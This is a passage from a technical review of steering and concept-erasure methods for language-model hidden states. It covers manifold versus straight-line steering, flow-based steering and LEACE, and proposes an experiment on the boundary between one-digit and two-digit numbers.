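where *ŵ* is the unit direction. In a layer with 4,096 units, λ = 1 adds a vector 1/64 as long as the average hidden state. An experimenter could then compare layers by the slope of the response. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures steerability in this way, by fitting a straight line to the difference between the model's scores for two answers as the steering strength increases.

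A second possibility is that fewer layers remain to process a later edit. The model has 32 layers, so an edit at layer 5 passes through many more of them than an edit at layer 16. The random vectors also lost most of their effect between these layers, which fits either explanation. Neither explanation accounts for layer 23, where the category direction had three times the effect it had at layer 16, although fewer layers remained. Layer 23 is also near the peak of the number geometry, and the category direction had 34 times the effect of a random one there, so it was not inert.

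The position of the edit may matter too, and Cacioli doesn't say which tokens the edit changed. By layer 16 the model may already have copied what it needs from the two numbers to the position where it produces the answer, so changing the numbers' hidden states would come too late, even if the model had used their geometry earlier. The probe was also trained on sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", while the test used comparison questions. A direction that fits one kind of sentence may fit another less well, particularly in later layers, where more context has been mixed in.

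Even the early effect could be due to size instead of category. Two-digit numbers are larger than one-digit ones, so the category direction partly tracks size. Among the numbers 4 to 20, category alone accounts for 74% of the variance in logarithmic size. Pushing along this direction could therefore change the answer to "Which is larger?" by increasing the size the model represents, whether or not the model uses the number of digits. Random directions can't rule this out because almost none of them is related to size. A better control would be a probe trained only on the numbers 10 to 20, to separate those below 15 from the rest. Its direction would also point towards larger numbers, but its training numbers would all have two digits.

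In the companion preprint on number size, Cacioli also found an early effect and no later one, and limited the conclusion to "our patching intervention", which is more defensible. The agreement between the two studies adds little evidence if both scaled their vectors the same way.

Some evidence also links visible geometry to causal effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors for 36 behaviours, each with its own dataset. Each vector was the difference between the average hidden states for examples with and without the behaviour. Steering had a larger effect and backfired on fewer examples when the two groups were better separated along the vector's direction. This comparison is between behaviours, not layers, so it doesn't contradict Cacioli's numbers, but it is evidence against a general rule that clear geometry has no causal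 effect.

### Why a straight path can leave the normal region

Adding a multiple of one vector moves a hidden state in a straight line, which can take it off the curve if the model's normal hidden states lie on one. Suppose they are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each of two categories covers half of it. Each category's mean is only 0.64 from the centre, because averaging points on the circle gives a point inside it. The point halfway between the two means is the centre, which is a distance of 1 from every state the model normally produces. The later layers have never received such a state, so we may learn little about the categories from their response to it.

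Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare this with a path that follows the curve. If *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> are the start and the end and *t* runs from 0 to 1, the two paths are

$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

$$\pi_{\text{manifold}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad u_i = s^{-1}(h_i).$$

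The function *s* turns a position along the curve into a hidden state, and *s*<sup>−1</sup> does the reverse. Linear steering averages the hidden states, whereas manifold steering averages their positions along the curve. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or their equivalent in more dimensions.)

On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced weekdays, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. The curved path follows the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday.

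### From hidden states to outputs and back

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in a reduced 64-dimensional space. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Correct answers got most of the probability and neighbouring answers got most of the rest, so the outputs for weekdays also form a loop.

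They then tested the connection in both directions. In the first test they replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points on each path and recorded the outputs. To score a path, they averaged the distance between its outputs and the nearest point on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance between two sets of probabilities:

$$d(p,q) = -\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they overlap less. In the reverse test, the researchers started from a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it. They used *R*², where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely these hidden states followed the activation curve, and scored the straight path the same way.

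| Task | Distance from normal outputs, straight path | Same, curved path | Match to the activation curve, straight path | Same, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On the curved path, probability moved from each answer to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes got more probability than any single answer. A sudden switch in the answer during straight-line steering may therefore be caused by the path rather than by a category border in the model.

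The first test somewhat favours the curved path, because that path runs through or near averages of real hidden states, which should give fairly normal outputs. Testing a path of short straight segments joining each day to the next would show whether the smooth curve adds anything beyond visiting the days in the right order. The reverse test is stronger evidence because it starts from the outputs, but the search covered only 32 of the dimensions in which the team had fitted the curve. Quite different hidden states outside those 32 dimensions might produce the same outputs.

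Two further experiments extend the result. In the first, the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words from a prompt that was a random walk over the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the predicted position along one side of the grid and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. In the second, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Following the straight path between two positions produced a blurred car that suddenly reappeared at the end, while following the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill.

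Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves are almost proportional, with correlations of 0.89 for months and 0.99 or more for the other three language tasks. Straight-line distances between hidden states correlated with the output distances at only 0.36 to 0.89. This supports the curved description, but the correlation along the curves is largely insensitive to warping at any single step. If 26 points were evenly spaced on the output curve, and the middle step on the activation curve were 1.8 times as long as the others, the correlation would still be about 0.999, so a jump like the one Cacioli found between 9 and 10 could go undetected.

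All of these tasks have a known order and a one-word answer that shows the concept directly. The researchers raise the open question of whether the method works for a less orderly concept, such as a model's tendency to flatter.

### Unintended changes and learned paths

A curved representation can also link two properties, so that an edit aimed at one changes the other. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread. The hidden states for different averages formed a curve.

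The team then tried to shift a prediction centred on 300 to 500 by moving the hidden state halfway towards the average state for 700. The prediction's centre reached 500, but its spread became much too large, as it would in an equal mixture of bell curves centred on 300 and 700. If each curve has a standard deviation of 100, the mixture has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Moving the hidden state along the fitted curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

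This study also shows why a probe's direction can be a poor guide to steering. A probe trained to distinguish averages of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represented the average everywhere. The direction that best reads out a property may also differ from the direction in which the hidden states move when the property changes. When the team steered along a difference between two probes, the outputs again lost their normal shape. A path built from a family of probes worked better, but only for averages between 300 and 500.

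Flow-based steering drops the assumption of a known curve and learns the path. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train an extra network *v*<sub>θ</sub> that takes the current hidden state, the time *t* and a written description *c* of the desired concept, and returns a direction of movement. The edit follows these directions for a total time *T* in *N* small steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k,\tfrac{kT}{N},c\right).$$

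If *v*<sub>θ</sub> always returned the same vector for a concept, this would reduce to ordinary steering, with *T* as the dose.

AxBench is a benchmark for steering towards thousands of written concepts. An automatic judge gives each text a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. For concepts absent from training, flow-based steering scored 1.015 on the 2-billion-weight Gemma-2, against 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. On the 9-billion-weight version the advantage was small, at 1.113 against 1.091. The learned paths were curved, since the later steps of a ten-step path pointed in similar directions but the early ones pointed elsewhere. A one-step version scored 0.837 on the smaller model.

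There is only weak evidence that the curved paths in the two kinds of study reflect the same geometry. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve to hidden states that the model produces without intervention, whereas Jin and colleagues trained their path to produce text with the desired concept, and nothing in that training requires the path to stay near normal hidden states. The extra network also has 97.6 million weights on the smaller model, so its success may depend partly on what it has learned rather than on structure already in the layer. The drop with one step is similarly ambiguous, because fewer steps also mean less computation.

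How close the best edit is to a straight line may depend on the concept. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steers a model by adding small trained changes to its attention weights, so the effect on the hidden states varies with the text. The average shift in the hidden states matched the ordinary steering vector more closely for some concepts than for others.

### Removing the category

Steering usually adds something to a hidden state, while concept erasure tries to take a category out and leave the rest. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive the smallest edit that makes the covariance between the hidden states *X*′ and the category *Z* zero:

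$$\mathrm{Cov}(X',Z)=0.$$

With two categories, this means that both have the same average hidden state. No linear classifier can then lower its average cross-entropy below that of a constant guess. When the category of each input is known, the edit is

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z-E[Z]),$$

where Σ<sub>XZ</sub> is the covariance between hidden states and category, and Σ<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>+</sup> is the inverse (or nearest equivalent) of the category's own variance. For two categories, this just shifts each group until the averages coincide. The last row of the table of edits is an example. The averages were 1.2 and 5.8, so the /ba/ sounds moved up by 2.3 and the /da/ sounds moved down by 2.3.

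A running model doesn't come with category labels, so there is also a version that doesn't need them, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses as its main eraser. With *W* for the rescaling that makes the hidden states vary equally in all directions, it can be written as

$$x' = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

*P* picks out the part that covaries with the category after rescaling, *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling, and μ is the average hidden state. For two categories, this removes one direction from the layer. The six-sound layer has only one direction, so this would put all the sounds at 3.5.

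*MidSteer* (2026) connects this erasure to steering by subtracting a hidden state's component along the category direction. The two are the same if the hidden states average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. The paper defines switching two categories as reversing the sign of the covariance instead of setting it to zero. In the six-sound layer, switching would mirror the sounds around 3.5, moving the sound at 1 to 6.

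Erasing a category is different from flattening its boundary. The known-label edit moves six evenly spaced sounds at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The third and fourth sounds are now 2 apart, while all other neighbours are still 1 apart. The edit has removed the category but created a gap at the boundary.

Erasure can also remove information that an experimenter wants to keep. Because category and size are closely related for the numbers 4 to 20, no linear readout of an erased layer could explain more than 26% of the variance in the logarithm of their size. Some newer methods protect a second label. SPLINCE, for example, preserves the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen task. The 26% limit would still apply, because it follows solely from the zero covariance between the hidden states and category.

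A category can also remain recoverable when its covariance with the representation is zero. Suppose one category always produces an activation of 0, and the other produces −1 half of the time and 1 otherwise. The averages are equal, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy. But if the categories are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 75% of cases correctly, and squaring the activation separates the categories perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore tests erased representations with nonlinear classifiers too. It also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group of a task, because averages that match overall can still differ within the groups.

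Weakening a category direction removes even less. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that weakens some directions without deleting them. New linear probes trained on the filtered states were as accurate as before, at 89.3% on average over three models and seven targets, because a probe can make up for weaker activations with larger weights. LEACE did reduce the accuracy of new probes. The researchers generated no text after erasure, so they don't know whether the models' behaviour changed.

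Nonlinear erasure can come closer to complete removal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies and tested the result with three new kinds of classifier. The classifiers identified gender 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, and could still identify the person's profession 73% to 75% of the time. On another dataset, one classifier was about 7 points above the guessing rate, so how complete the removal is depends on the data and the classifier. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a trade-off for its own method, where keeping fewer dimensions made the category harder to recover.

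### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure the warping at a category boundary before and after any of these edits, although one may exist outside the work on steering and erasure. Steering studies mostly measure outputs, and erasure studies measure what new classifiers can recover, so neither shows how the edits affected the distances between neighbouring points on a continuum.

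Numbers would make the experiment fairly easy. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.57 times the average of the others, whereas logarithmic spacing would give 1.05. An experimenter could subtract a third of that step from the hidden state of every two-digit number:

$$h'_n = h_n - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(h_{10}-h_9) \quad \text{for } n \ge 10.$$

The gap between 9 and 10 would shrink to the expected size, and distances within each category would not change. A linear probe should still tell the categories apart, which would confirm that the edit had reduced the stretch without removing the category.

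If the stretch causes the model's extra confidence about pairs that cross the boundary, the edit should reduce that extra confidence, while the same shift applied to the numbers from 15 upwards should not. The experimenter would also have to check that later layers don't restore the gap and that the edited states still lie among those the model normally produces.
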